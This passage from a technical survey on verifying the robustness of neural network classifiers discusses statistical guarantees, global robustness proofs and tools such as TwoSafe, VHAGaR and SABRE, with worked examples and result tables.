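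Poor sampling may explain some of the others. Blohm and colleagues had no new images, so they added random noise to validation images. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, so a sample of 989,534 must contain many noisy copies of the same photographs. For one MNIST network, five of the six inconsistent runs used the same set of validation images.

They also prove a version of the theorem for a sample from the wrong distribution. If its total variation distance from the true distribution is $\Lambda$, the limit on exceptions becomes:

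$$\frac{\beta+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}$$

In the stricter version, a distance of 0.005 raises the limit from 1% to 102%, which makes it meaningless. Noisy copies of old photographs are probably much further than 0.005 from a distribution of new ones, so this theorem doesn't explain why most runs succeeded. A more likely reason is that the method uses only two numbers per image, radius and confidence. Noisy copies may reproduce the spread of these numbers quite well even if they are a poor substitute for new images in other ways.

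### Proving most pairs safe and sampling the rest

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, use abstract interpretation to decide where to sample. They draw both inputs, $x$ and $x'$, from the data distribution and require:

$$\Pr\big(\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le k\|x-x'\|\;\big|\;\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge1-\beta$$

If two inputs happen to be close, their scores should almost always differ by at most $k$ times the distance between them. The condition concerns scores, so two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can satisfy it.

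The algorithm places two copies of the network side by side, so that a pair of inputs becomes a single input to a larger network. Abstract interpretation then works backwards from the outputs that violate the condition to a set of polyhedra that contains every input pair that could produce them. Every pair outside the polyhedra provably satisfies the condition. The polyhedra are approximate and can also contain pairs that satisfy it, so the algorithm samples pairs inside them and runs the network on these to estimate the share of real violations.

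Concentrating samples on an important region and then correcting for its mass is a form of importance sampling. Suppose the polyhedra contain 1% of the relevant pairs and half of those are violations, so the true violation rate is 0.5%. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.14 percentage points with 10,000 ordinary samples, but about ±0.01 points, or 14 times narrower, if all the samples are drawn inside the polyhedra.

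This correction requires the mass of the polyhedra, and therefore a known or assumed data distribution. Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown, but a result for random pixels would be little evidence about photographs. The algorithm also compares its estimate with $\beta$ without a margin for sampling error, so a network that narrowly fails the condition could pass.

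The condition would also apply to almost no pairs of real images. Geng and colleagues found no two MNIST images of the same digit within 0.05 of each other, so independent draws would almost never produce a close pair. Mangal and colleagues reported no experiments, so it is unclear how the method would perform on image classifiers.

### Following probabilities through the layers

Probabilistic abstract interpretation propagates a distribution through the network instead of a set. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each uniformly distributed between −3 and 3. Both neurons in the first layer compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$. An ordinary box analysis finds that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 6. The probabilistic version finds that both outputs are zero with probability 1/2, and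 otherwise both are positive.

Tracking an exact distribution is infeasible for a large network, so Zhang and Wiklicky divide the space into a grid and let one point represent each cell. For MNIST, they reduce each image to 16 blocks that are either dark or bright. This gives $2^{16}=65{,}536$ cells, whose probabilities they estimate from about 40,000 images, so at least a third of the cells contain no image.

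A second paper replaces the grid with clusters (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026, *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*). The method runs the network only on the centre of each cluster and assigns the whole cluster's probability mass to the result. In one example, the two centres produce values of about −0.39 and 0.39 for the first output, but the inputs in those clusters produce values from −2 to 2. An ordinary zonotope would compute that range exactly, because the layer is affine.

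The results describe typical behaviour and are not sound, and Zhang and Wiklicky acknowledge this by calling the framework "not safe". The analysis misses an adversarial example that shares a cell or cluster with ordinary images. The method could show which inputs are worth a proof, but it cannot replace one, and neither paper proves robustness for a network.

### Sampling from a generator

A generative model can supply as many independent inputs as a sampling method needs. It turns a vector of random noise $z$ into an artificial image $G(z)$. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use a separate generator $G_c$ for each class $c$ and define global robustness as:

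$$\Pr_z\big(\forall z':\|z-z'\|\le\varepsilon\Rightarrow F(G_c(z'))=c\big)\ge1-\beta$$

To check this, they propose joining the generator to the classifier, sampling noise vectors, and using a verifier to try to prove that the ball around each one is robust. With 10,000 samples, the estimated share of robust balls would be accurate to about one percentage point. This share would be an estimate for the generator's distribution, although each proof would cover every noise vector in its ball.

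Balls around noise vectors cover variation that small pixel balls miss, because nearby noise vectors usually produce similar digits with slightly different strokes. But these balls leave out most of the pixel changes that an attacker could make.

Fijalkow and Gupta did not carry out the full check because each proof took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes. At one minute each, 10,000 proofs would take about a week. Instead, they searched for counterexamples and measured how often classifiers gave the intended label to digits from two generators. One generator learned from ordinary MNIST images, and the other from a set that also included rotated, slanted and shifted copies.

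| Classifier | MNIST test set | Ordinary generator | Generator with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary training | 99.79% | 98.89% | 92.82% |
| Large, ordinary training | 99.80% | 99.38% | 93.80% |
| Large, trained on altered copies | 99.84% | 99.25% | 97.66% |

All three classifiers have almost perfect accuracy on the test set, but accuracy falls by up to seven percentage points when the digits come from a different source. A guarantee for digits from one generator could therefore be badly wrong for digits from another.

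Some of the errors come from the generator. Five people looked at 100 generated digits, and four of the images were unrecognisable or looked like the wrong digit. The classifiers matched the ordinary generator's intended label more often than these people did, so some of the classifiers' "correct" answers may be for images that no person could read.

Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two generators on separate halves of a larger dataset and got nearly the same results from both. This suggests the particular training images matter little. It doesn't show that either generator covers all real handwriting, since both learned from the same source.

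### Random perturbations are much weaker than attacks

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, generate handwritten characters with a probabilistic program, which builds each one from a series of random choices. They use PAC verification, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The aim is to estimate the share of non-robust inputs to within a margin $a$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, this many independent yes-or-no results are enough:

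$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2a^2}$$

A margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence requires 18,445 characters. The largest experiment used 800, which gives a margin of 4.8 points.

Li and colleagues perturb each character at random and accept it as robust if the chance that a perturbation changes its label is at most a threshold $t$. They do not prove that the label stays the same throughout the ball around the character. About 95% of characters passed at $t=10^{-5}$, 86% at $10^{-10}$ and 74% at $10^{-15}$.

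A chance of $10^{-15}$ is too small to estimate by just trying random perturbations, so Li and colleagues estimate it in stages. They start with 200 random perturbations, keep the 10% that come closest to changing the label, create new variations that are at least as close, and repeat. Each round reaches events about ten times rarer, so 15 rounds reach $10^{-15}$. This took so long that they ran it on only 60 of the 800 characters and used regression to predict the results for the other 740. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover the errors in those predictions.

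Even a threshold of $10^{-15}$ is lenient compared with a proof. Random pixel changes mostly cancel out, so if a score is the sum of 784 pixels, an attacker can shift it by about 48 standard deviations of a random shift. A chance of $10^{-15}$ corresponds to only about 8 standard deviations. A character with a lead of that size could therefore pass, although an attacker could overcome a lead six times as large.

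gRoMA, the tool by Levy and colleagues, also uses random perturbations but starts from real images. It gives each class a score, which is the chance that a random perturbation of up to 0.04 changes the network's confidence in that class by less than 0.07. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on 100 images per class, counting only images that it classified correctly. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane images all showed one model of airliner, the Airbus A320-200, so that score doesn't cover aeroplanes in general.

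Levy and colleagues report that the chance of an error above five percentage points is less than 0.16% for every class. This figure depends on an assumption about how much the scores of individual images vary. Hoeffding's inequality requires the full range of possible values, which is 0 to 1 for a probability, but they used a range of five standard deviations either side of the average, based on a bell curve. With the full range, 100 images give no useful limit on the chance of a five-point error, and a limit of 0.16% would require about 1,430 images per class.

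The ranking of the classes is uncertain too. Aeroplanes and ships differ by only 0.39 points, and the reported chance of error implies that the average score for ships has a standard error of almost 0.3 points, so another 100 images could easily narrow the gap or remove it.

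## Can robustness be proved for all pairs of inputs at once?

A statistical guarantee allows a small share of exceptions. Ruling them out requires a proof about all pairs of nearby inputs in a region.

A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of nearby inputs that the network labels differently, and checking a pair takes two runs. Local robustness fixes a reference input and its label in advance, so one run on a perturbed input can reveal a violation. Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that global robustness has no fixed reference. Because it compares two runs, global robustness is a hyperproperty, meaning a property that relates several runs.

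Boetius and Leue turn the claim into an ordinary verification problem by building one large network:

1. The large network takes an input $x$ and a change $t$ whose entries lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Its first part outputs $x$ and $x'=x+t$, and moves any entry of $x'$ that has left the allowed range back to the edge.
3. Two copies of the original network process $x$ and $x'$.
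4. The last part combines the scores into one number, which is negative exactly when the pair violates the property.

The added parts only need minimums and maximums, which ReLUs can compute exactly because $\max(a,b)=\text{ReLU}(a-b)+b$. An existing verifier can then try to prove that the final number is never negative.

The difficulty is keeping the bounds precise. Suppose two copies of the two-neuron network $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ get the same input from the unit square, so their outputs must be equal. If a verifier encloses each copy in its own zonotope, each copy adds its own error term for the unstable neuron. Subtracting the outputs then leaves $0.25e'-0.25e''$, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. Specialised methods avoid much of this error by tracking the difference between the two copies through every layer.

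### Two definitions based on confidence

To exempt pairs that lie on either side of a decision boundary, Athavale and colleagues restrict the claim to confident inputs. Their asymmetric definition requires only one input of each pair to have a confidence above a threshold $\tau$:

$$\forall x,x'\in X:\;\|x-x'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \text{conf}(x)>\tau\;\Rightarrow\;F(x)=F(x')$$

The symmetric definition applies only when both inputs are confident:

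$$\forall x,x'\in X:\;\|x-x'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,\ \text{conf}(x)>\tau\ \text{ and }\ \text{conf}(x')>\tau\;\Rightarrow\;F(x)=F(x')$$

A network with the asymmetric property also has the symmetric one, at the same threshold and at any higher one. A one-dimensional classifier shows that the reverse is false. It gives label 0 the score $x$ and label 1 the score 0, so it switches labels at $x=0$. Its confidence reaches 75% at $x=\pm\ln 3\approx\pm1.10$.

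With $\tau=0.75$ and $\varepsilon=1.5$, the symmetric property holds because confident inputs with different labels are at least 2.20 apart. The asymmetric property fails because the input 1.1 gets label 0 with a confidence just above 0.75, while −0.4, which is 1.5 away, gets label 1. For this $\varepsilon$, the symmetric property holds when $\tau$ is above about 0.68, and the asymmetric property holds when $\tau$ is above about 0.82.

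The symmetric definition suits a system that passes doubtful inputs to a person. Athavale and colleagues describe a dog photograph that the network labels correctly with 95% confidence. After someone alters a few pixels, the network labels it a cat with 60% confidence. A system that rejects every label below 80% confidence would not act on this wrong label.

But an attacker can also start from an input that is classified with low confidence. Suppose the original input is −0.4, which the one-dimensional classifier correctly gives label 1 with 60% confidence. Moving it to 1.1 produces label 0 with more than 75% confidence. The system would have rejected the original input, but it accepts the altered one with the wrong label. The asymmetric property rules out this attack, which the symmetric property permits.

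Both definitions also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change any label, but it moves the 75% point in the example from 1.10 to 0.11. A threshold of 0.9 can therefore be lenient for one network and strict for another.

### How to describe two nearby inputs

Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, uses three zonotopes: one for each run and one for the difference between them. All three share the same terms $e_1,e_2,\dots$. The starting zonotopes must describe exactly the pairs that lie in the input range and at most $\varepsilon$ apart. For one input between 0 and 1 with $\varepsilon=0.1$, most of the obvious ways to write this go wrong:

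| Approach | $x$ | $x'$ | $x-x'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same term for both | $0.5+0.5e_1$ | $0.5+0.5e_1$ | $0.1e_2$ |
| Separate terms | $0.5+0.5e_1$ | $0.5+0.5e_2$ | $0.5e_1-0.5e_2$ |
| Separate terms and a free difference | $0.5+0.5e_1$ | $0.5+0.5e_2$ | $0.1e_3$ |
| Extra term for $x'$ | $0.5+0.5e_1$ | $0.5+0.5e_1+0.1e_2$ | $-0.1e_2$ |
| Halo | $0.5+0.45e_1+0.05e_2$ | $0.5+0.45e_1+0.05e_3$ | $0.05e_2-0.05e_3$ |

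Using the same term for both inputs is unsound because the formulas for $x$ and $x'$ are then identical, so the only pairs that satisfy all three columns have a difference of zero. A proof would therefore not cover the pair 0 and 0.1.

Separate terms for $x$ and $x'$ are sound but far too loose, because they allow a difference of up to 1 instead of 0.1. Giving the difference its own term fixes its range but treats it as independent of the inputs. This matters in later layers, where the method computes expressions such as $(x-x')-0.5x$. The computed range is then −0.6 to 0.1, but the true range is −0.55 to 0.05, because $x'$ must also lie between 0 and 1.

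An extra term for $x'$ lets that input range from −0.1 to 1.1, so the verifier could report a counterexample outside the input space. Shrinking the shared coefficient to 0.4 would keep $x'$ within the input space, but $x$ would then cover only 0.1 to 0.9.

The halo version avoids these problems. The shared term $e_1$ chooses a point between 0.05 and 0.95, and each input can then move up to 0.05 from that point independently, so both inputs stay between 0 and 1 and within 0.1 of each other. The halo version also includes every allowed pair. If two inputs are at most 0.1 apart, their midpoint is within 0.05 of both. If the midpoint falls outside the range from 0.05 to 0.95, the nearest point in that range works instead. Athavale and colleagues checked this equivalence with the proof assistant Isabelle.

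For an input between $l$ and $u$ with centre $c$ and half-width $r$, the general formulas are:

$$x=c+\Big(r-\frac\varepsilon2\Big)e_1+\frac\varepsilon2e_2,\qquad x'=c+\Big(r-\frac\varepsilon2\Big)e_1+\frac\varepsilon2e_3$$

Each input dimension gets its own three terms. Athavale and colleagues call the result a differential halo zonotope.

### How the difference passes through the network

An affine layer is easy to handle. Both runs add the same constants, so these cancel, and the difference $d$ becomes $Wd$.

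At a ReLU, the output difference lies between zero and the input difference, because ReLU never decreases and never pushes two numbers further apart. A verifier can enclose the possible output differences between two lines, as it does for a single ReLU. TwoSafe's rule also uses the zonotope of one of the runs.

The two-neuron network shows the benefit. On the unit square with $\varepsilon=0.1$, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences between the two runs' inputs, each from −0.1 to 0.1. The neuron for $x_1+x_2$ is always on, so its outputs differ by $d_1+d_2$. The neuron for $x_1-x_2$ is unstable, and its inputs differ by $d_1-d_2$, which ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. Its outputs therefore differ by $\tfrac12(d_1-d_2)$, give or take 0.1. Adding the two neurons gives:

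$$1.5d_1+0.5d_2\pm0.1\;\in\;[-0.3,\,0.3]$$

The true difference between the two runs ranges from −0.2 to 0.2. Subtracting their zonotopes gives −0.7 to 0.7, even with linked inputs, because each run still has its own error term.

### Comparing the labels

TwoSafe then tries to rule out every possible change of label. For each pair of different labels $j$ and $k$, it checks whether the first run could output $j$ with high confidence while the second run outputs $k$.

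Softmax confidence is not linear, so TwoSafe replaces it with a condition on the scores. If the top score leads the runner-up by $g$, the confidence is at most $1/(1+e^{-g})$. A confidence above $\tau$ therefore requires a lead greater than:

$$\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

This margin is 0.41 for $\tau=0.6$, 2.20 for $\tau=0.9$ and 4.60 for $\tau=0.99$. A linear program, which is an optimisation problem with only linear conditions, searches for values of the terms that meet three conditions:

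$$s_j-s_i\ge\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\ \text{ for every } i\ne j$$

$$s'_k-s'_i\ge\ln\frac{\tau'}{1-\tau'}\ \text{ for every } i\ne k$$

$$d=s-s'$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the score zonotopes of the two runs, and $d$ is the difference zonotope. Setting $\tau'=\tau$ checks the symmetric property. Setting $\tau'=0.5$ makes the second margin zero and checks the asymmetric one. If no label pair has a solution, the property holds. Five labels require up to 20 linear programs.

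For example, let the two-neuron network's output be the score for label A, and let label B have a constant score of 1. To go from a confident A to any B, the output must fall by at least the margin. The difference zonotope limits the fall to 0.3, which proves the asymmetric property for confidence thresholds above about 57%. For the symmetric property, the output must fall by twice the margin, so the proof works for thresholds above about 54%. With the looser limit of 0.7, these thresholds would be 67% and 59%.

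The margin is exact for two labels but conservative for more. With five labels, if the top label leads each of the other four by 2.20, its confidence is only 69%. A proof at $\tau=0.9$ must therefore also cover some inputs that the definition exempts.

### Splitting without losing pairs

A solution to the linear program may be a real counterexample or an artefact of the approximation, so TwoSafe checks it by running the network on the pair of inputs. If it is an artefact, the tool splits the problem and tries again.

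TwoSafe splits a term of the zonotope rather than the input range. In the halo example, splitting $e_1$ at zero gives one part in which both inputs range from 0 to 0.55 and another in which they range from 0.45 to 1. The parts overlap by 0.1, which is $\varepsilon$, so every allowed pair lies in at least one of them. Cutting the input range at 0.5 for both runs would be unsound, because neither half would contain the pair 0.48 and 0.53. TwoSafe can also split the terms that move the two inputs apart. It chooses the term with the largest estimated influence on the output.

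### What TwoSafe proved

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a limit of two hours per query. An earlier tool for the asymmetric property had handled at most 15 ReLUs. The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved in each case.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | $\varepsilon$ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 in 1.5 s | 0.6 in 2.0 s |
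| Particle detection at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 in 0.7 s | 0.8 in 58 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 in 6,742 s | 0.6 in 6,914 s |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 in 1.4 s | 0.6 in 11 s |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 in 2.5 s | 0.9 in 11 s |

The lowest threshold tested was 0.6. For the particle network, TwoSafe timed out on the asymmetric property at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and on the symmetric property at 0.6 and 0.7. For ACAS Xu, it timed out only on the asymmetric property at 0.6.

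For the activity network at $\varepsilon=0.01$, the asymmetric check ran out of memory at 0.6 and 0.7 and timed out at 0.8 and 0.9. The symmetric check timed out at 0.7 and 0.8 and found a counterexample at 0.6. That counterexample also disproves the asymmetric property at 0.6, because two confident inputs with different labels violate both definitions.

Size alone does not explain the running times. The activity network has the most inputs and ReLUs, but TwoSafe proved every result for it without splitting. The network was trained with L1 regularisation, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and tends to make verification easier. The ACAS Xu network has six layers, and its symmetric proof at 0.6 took 168,798 splits.

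The earlier tool, which gives two copies of the network to Marabou, matched TwoSafe only on the bar exam network. It ran out of memory on the activity network, and on the other two it either timed out or reported false counterexamples. Its approximation of softmax can be wrong by up to 0.40 with five labels.

For three of the networks, the proofs cover the whole normalised input range, such as −1 to 1 for each of the 561 sensor values. The ACAS Xu proofs cover at most about 0.02% of the normalised input space, because three of the five inputs are confined to intervals of length 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05. The other two inputs run from −0.5 to 0.5.

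### Which test inputs get the guarantee

A confidence-based proof protects a test input only if that input lies in the verified box and has a confidence above $\tau$. The share of a test set $T$ that qualifies is:

$$\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in T: x\in X \text{ and } \text{conf}(x)>\tau\}}{|T|}$$

Under the asymmetric property, each qualifying input has a verified perturbation ball, or at least the part of the ball inside the box. Qualifying inputs that the network classifies correctly therefore count towards certified accuracy. The guarantee also applies to new qualifying inputs when the network is in use. Nobody has to run a verifier again, because classifying an input already gives its confidence.

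Athavale and colleagues do not report this share for any network. They did look for zonotope centres with high enough confidence, and found some for every network except ACAS Xu. There may be no input in the ACAS Xu box that reaches the threshold, in which case the proof would be true but would not guarantee robustness for any input.

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) presents VHAGaR, a tool that looks for the minimal globally robust bound, the lowest confidence at which the network is globally robust. Confidence here is the top score's lead over the runner-up. If the lead is at least the bound, no allowed perturbation changes the label. This guarantee is asymmetric. In the one-dimensional example with $\varepsilon=1.5$, the bound is 1.5.

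VHAGaR turns the question around and searches for the most confident input whose label a perturbation can change:

$$\max_{x,x'}\;\text{lead}(x)\quad\text{such that } x' \text{ is an allowed perturbation of } x \text{ and } F(x')\ne F(x)$$

It describes both runs as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU has a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Any pair the solver finds gives a lower limit on the bound, and the solver also computes an upper limit. Users can stop the solver at any time and keep the interval between the limits.

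Two copies of the network mean twice as many on–off variables, so the worst-case running time grows with the square of what a single copy needs. VHAGaR reduces the work in two ways:

- **Relations between the runs.** If the perturbation blackens one pixel, any neuron that does not depend on that pixel has the same value in both runs, so one on–off variable is enough. A first-layer neuron with a positive weight on the pixel can only have a lower or equal value in the perturbed run.
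- **An attack without a fixed starting image.** The attack starts from up to 10,000 inputs with a wide range of confidences. It adjusts the inputs and their perturbations together to find confident inputs whose labels can change. The best one gives the solver a lower limit, and the neuron states that most of the successful inputs share tell it where to search first.

In an ablation study, VHAGaR was 78.6 times faster than a version without these two additions.

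The table gives results for L-infinity perturbations, with a limit of three hours per query. All confidences are percentages of the highest lead that any input can produce, averaged over classes.

| Network | Neurons | $\varepsilon$ | Minimal globally robust bound | Most confident dataset image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 100 | 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
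| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 30% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 30% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 46% |

In both rows with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is higher than the confidence of the most confident image, so on these averages the guarantee covers none of the images. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, it covers some images for the 100-neuron and 2,077-neuron networks, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen don't report how many. For the other two networks, the interval is too wide to tell whether the guarantee covers any.

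The real coverage is probably lower than these figures suggest, because each bound applies only to a change from one class to one specific other class. Protection against every wrong label requires the highest of nine bounds, which is usually above the average.

The bounds are high partly because they cover meaningless noise as well as digits. For the 100-neuron network at $\varepsilon=0.1$, a search based on 70,000 dataset images found label changes only up to a confidence of 42%, compared with at least 80% for arbitrary inputs. A bound restricted to images of digits might therefore be much lower, although the search could have missed some label changes. Proving such a bound would require a formal description of "all images of digits" that a verifier could use, and nobody has one.

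The results also show how misleading a softmax threshold can be. For the 550-neuron MNIST network at $\varepsilon=0.05$, the lower limit of 23% corresponds to a lead of about 8.9, or a softmax confidence above 99.8%, so the network would almost certainly fail Athavale and colleagues' asymmetric property even at $\tau=0.99$.

VHAGaR also handles other perturbations. For the 2,077-neuron network, the bound is 2% for a black 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner, so nearly every confident input is safe from it. For shifts of one to three pixels in each direction, the bound is 99%, so almost no input has a guarantee.

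### Limits on how much the scores change

Some methods prove a limit on the change in the scores and leave labels aside. If no allowed perturbation changes output $i$ by more than $\gamma_i$, then:

$$\|x-x'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;|f_i(x)-f_i(x')|\le\gamma_i$$

Such a limit can hold even across a decision boundary. Wang, Huang and Zhu, in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, calculate such limits by connecting two copies of a network at every neuron. A basic twin encoding connects the copies only at the inputs and outputs. The interleaved version adds a variable for the difference at each neuron. If a neuron's input difference $d$ lies between $l\le0$ and $u\ge0$, its output difference lies between two lines:

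$$\frac{l(u-d)}{u-l}\;\le\;\text{ReLU}(z)-\text{ReLU}(z')\;\le\;\frac{u(d-l)}{u-l}$$

With $l=-0.2$ and $u=0.2$, these are the parallel lines in the two-neuron calculation above. Wang and colleagues give an example with three ReLUs, inputs between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The actual change in the output is at most 0.2. Linear bounds on the basic encoding give a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for this change, while the interleaved encoding gives −0.275 to 0.275.

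Wang and colleagues' full method divides the network into small parts, solves an optimisation problem for each part, and treats a few selected ReLUs exactly. For a network with 64 neurons, it finished in 50 seconds, while two exact methods did not finish within 24 hours. The largest network, an MNIST classifier with 5,824 neurons, took 3.5 hours at $\varepsilon=2/255$. For the two scores they report, the proved limits on the change were 1.521 and 1.175. Attacks produced changes of 0.519 and 0.407, so the largest possible change in each score lies between the attack value and the proved limit.

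Limits like these can also guarantee that a label won't change. If one of these two scores exceeds the other by more than $1.521+1.175=2.696$, no perturbation of this size can reverse their order. The guarantee again holds only for inputs classified with enough confidence, and the looser the limits, the larger the gap between the scores must be.

A limit on the output is more directly useful when the output is a measurement. Wang and colleagues simulated a car that uses a camera to estimate its distance from the car ahead. The control system stays safe if the estimate is wrong by at most 0.14. The network's largest error on the dataset was 0.0730, and perturbations of up to 2/255 could provably add at most 0.0568. The total, 0.1298, is below 0.14. But only the 0.0568 bound is proved for all images, so a new image could produce an error larger than 0.0730 even without a perturbation.

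### Splitting on the difference between two runs

When a limit is too loose, branch and bound can tighten it. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that splits on whether a neuron's input is larger in the first run or the second, instead of on whether the neuron is on or off.

In the two-neuron example, one such split gives the exact answer. If $d_1-d_2\ge0$, the unstable neuron's output difference lies between 0 and $d_1-d_2$. The total difference then lies between $d_1+d_2$ and $2d_1$, so it stays between −0.2 and 0.2. The case $d_1-d_2\le0$ gives the same limits, compared with −0.3 and 0.3 without the split.

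The method is still incomplete. Knowing in which run a neuron's input is larger isn't enough to tell whether the neuron is on in either run, so some approximation can remain even after every possible split.

SABRE first runs RaVeN, an existing method that does not split, and splits only if RaVeN fails. Fukuda and colleagues compared SABRE with two methods that split individual neurons. The last column of the table below gives the better result from those two methods.

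| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved without splitting | Added by splitting on differences | Added by splitting on neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. The time limits ranged from seven minutes for ACAS Xu to two hours for the hardest image problems.

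Splitting on differences did worse on CIFAR-10, mainly at the smallest distance between inputs. At $\varepsilon=1/256$, it solved 5 additional problems, compared with 16 for splitting on neurons. At $3/256$, it solved 8, compared with 4. Fukuda and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the network's many unstable neurons. When the two runs are very close, the approximation of the difference is already tight, and much of the remaining error comes from uncertainty about which neurons are on.

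The image results are global only within very small regions. Each problem covers pairs of images inside a box that extends at most 12/256 from one reference image in each pixel. A proof for such a box does not apply to a different photograph. Wang and colleagues' limits are looser, but they hold for the whole input domain.

### Networks with fewer regions to check

Another approach is to change the network so that it has few enough regions to list. Each region of a ReLU network corresponds to a combination of neurons being on or off, so a network with 88 neurons has up to $2^{88}$ regions, or about $3\times10^{26}$. *Global Robustness Verification Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces the Sliding Door Network, which is designed to have far fewer.

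The design divides the neurons of each layer into groups. The first group whose values are all positive becomes the "active door", and the network multiplies its values by a constant, which was 2 in the MNIST experiments. The first group whose values are all negative becomes the "inactive door", and the network sets its values to zero. All other groups pass on their values unchanged. Once the two doors in each layer are fixed, the whole network is affine up to its scores. A layer with $m$ groups has this many possible choices of doors, including the cases where one or both are missing:

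$$m(m-1)+2m+1=m^2+m+1$$

The smallest MNIST network that Sun and colleagues tested has 88 neurons, with 16 groups in one layer and 12 in the next. It has $273\times157=42{,}861$ combinations of doors, few enough for a computer to list. Each combination gives a set of linear inequalities that describes the inputs to which the network gives a particular label.

Sun and colleagues then find which regions touch each other and look for two suspicious shapes. One is a small region cut off from all others with the same label. The other is a narrow protrusion, where the label fills only a small share of a ball drawn around the region. If neither shape occurs, they call the network globally robust. The user decides what counts as small or narrow, so the result doesn't guarantee robustness within any particular distance $\varepsilon$. The label of a small isolated region could also be correct, for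 example if the region contains a rare kind of input.

In practice, the method also does not prove robustness. Sun and colleagues derive the inequalities exactly, but they sample points to find neighbouring regions and estimate their sizes. The largest distance in a sample can be smaller than the true radius, and sampling can miss a shared boundary.

The design also reduces accuracy somewhat. The four MNIST networks reached 95.08% to 95.45%, compared with 97.80% to 98.28% for ordinary networks of the same size, so they made more than twice as many errors. Sun and colleagues demonstrated the complete check only on artificial data with two input dimensions, where it found suspicious regions and classified the network as not globally robust. They also found adversarial examples for MNIST after shrinking the images to 4 by 4 pixels.

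## What limits the size of the networks and regions that can be verified?

TwoSafe ran out of time or memory on some queries about networks with 80 to 500 ReLUs. Proofs about one region at a time are possible for much larger networks. In the 2026 verification competition, tools proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But an exact verifier can take most of a day on a network with only 500 ReLUs, so the parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty.

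### Unstable neurons and depth

The number of unstable neurons, which may be on or off within the region, is a better guide. Wider regions make more neurons unstable. In the first layer, a neuron with input $z_0$ at the reference point and weights $w_j$ has this range over a full perturbation ball:

$$z_0\pm\varepsilon\sum_j|w_j|$$

Suppose a neuron has 784 weights with an average absolute value of 0.05, so their absolute values add up to 39.2. The neuron is unstable if $z_0$ is within 1.18 of zero at $\varepsilon=0.03$, or within 1.96 of zero at $\varepsilon=0.05$.

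Depth makes this worse because the shape around an unstable neuron includes extra points, which widen the ranges in the next layer. More neurons there then look unstable and add errors of their own. With boxes, errors build up even when every neuron is stable. Suppose a layer turns $a$ and $b$ into $a+b$ and $a-b$, plus constants that keep both neurons on. Two such layers produce $2a$ and $2b$ plus constants, so the true ranges double every two layers, but the boxes double at every layer. After ten layers, the true ranges are 32 times as wide as at the start and the boxes 1,024 times. Zonotopes avoid this error, but not the one from unstable neurons.

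*E-Globe* reports how the error of tuned linear bounds grows with the size of the region for ten MNIST images. The verifier needed a lower bound on the correct label's smallest lead over a competing label. The average gap between this bound and the true minimum was 0.47 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 35.5 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, so a ball ten times as wide had about 76 times the error.

Splitting reduces the error, but each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases. Verifiers can usually discard many cases together, but one of the competition's benchmarks shows why they can't always do so. It encodes logic formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A verifier that was fast on all such networks could also solve every formula of this kind quickly, which no known method can do. Four tools still solved all 100 formulas in the benchmark, so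 typical formulas are easier than the worst case.

### How many boxes would cover an input space?

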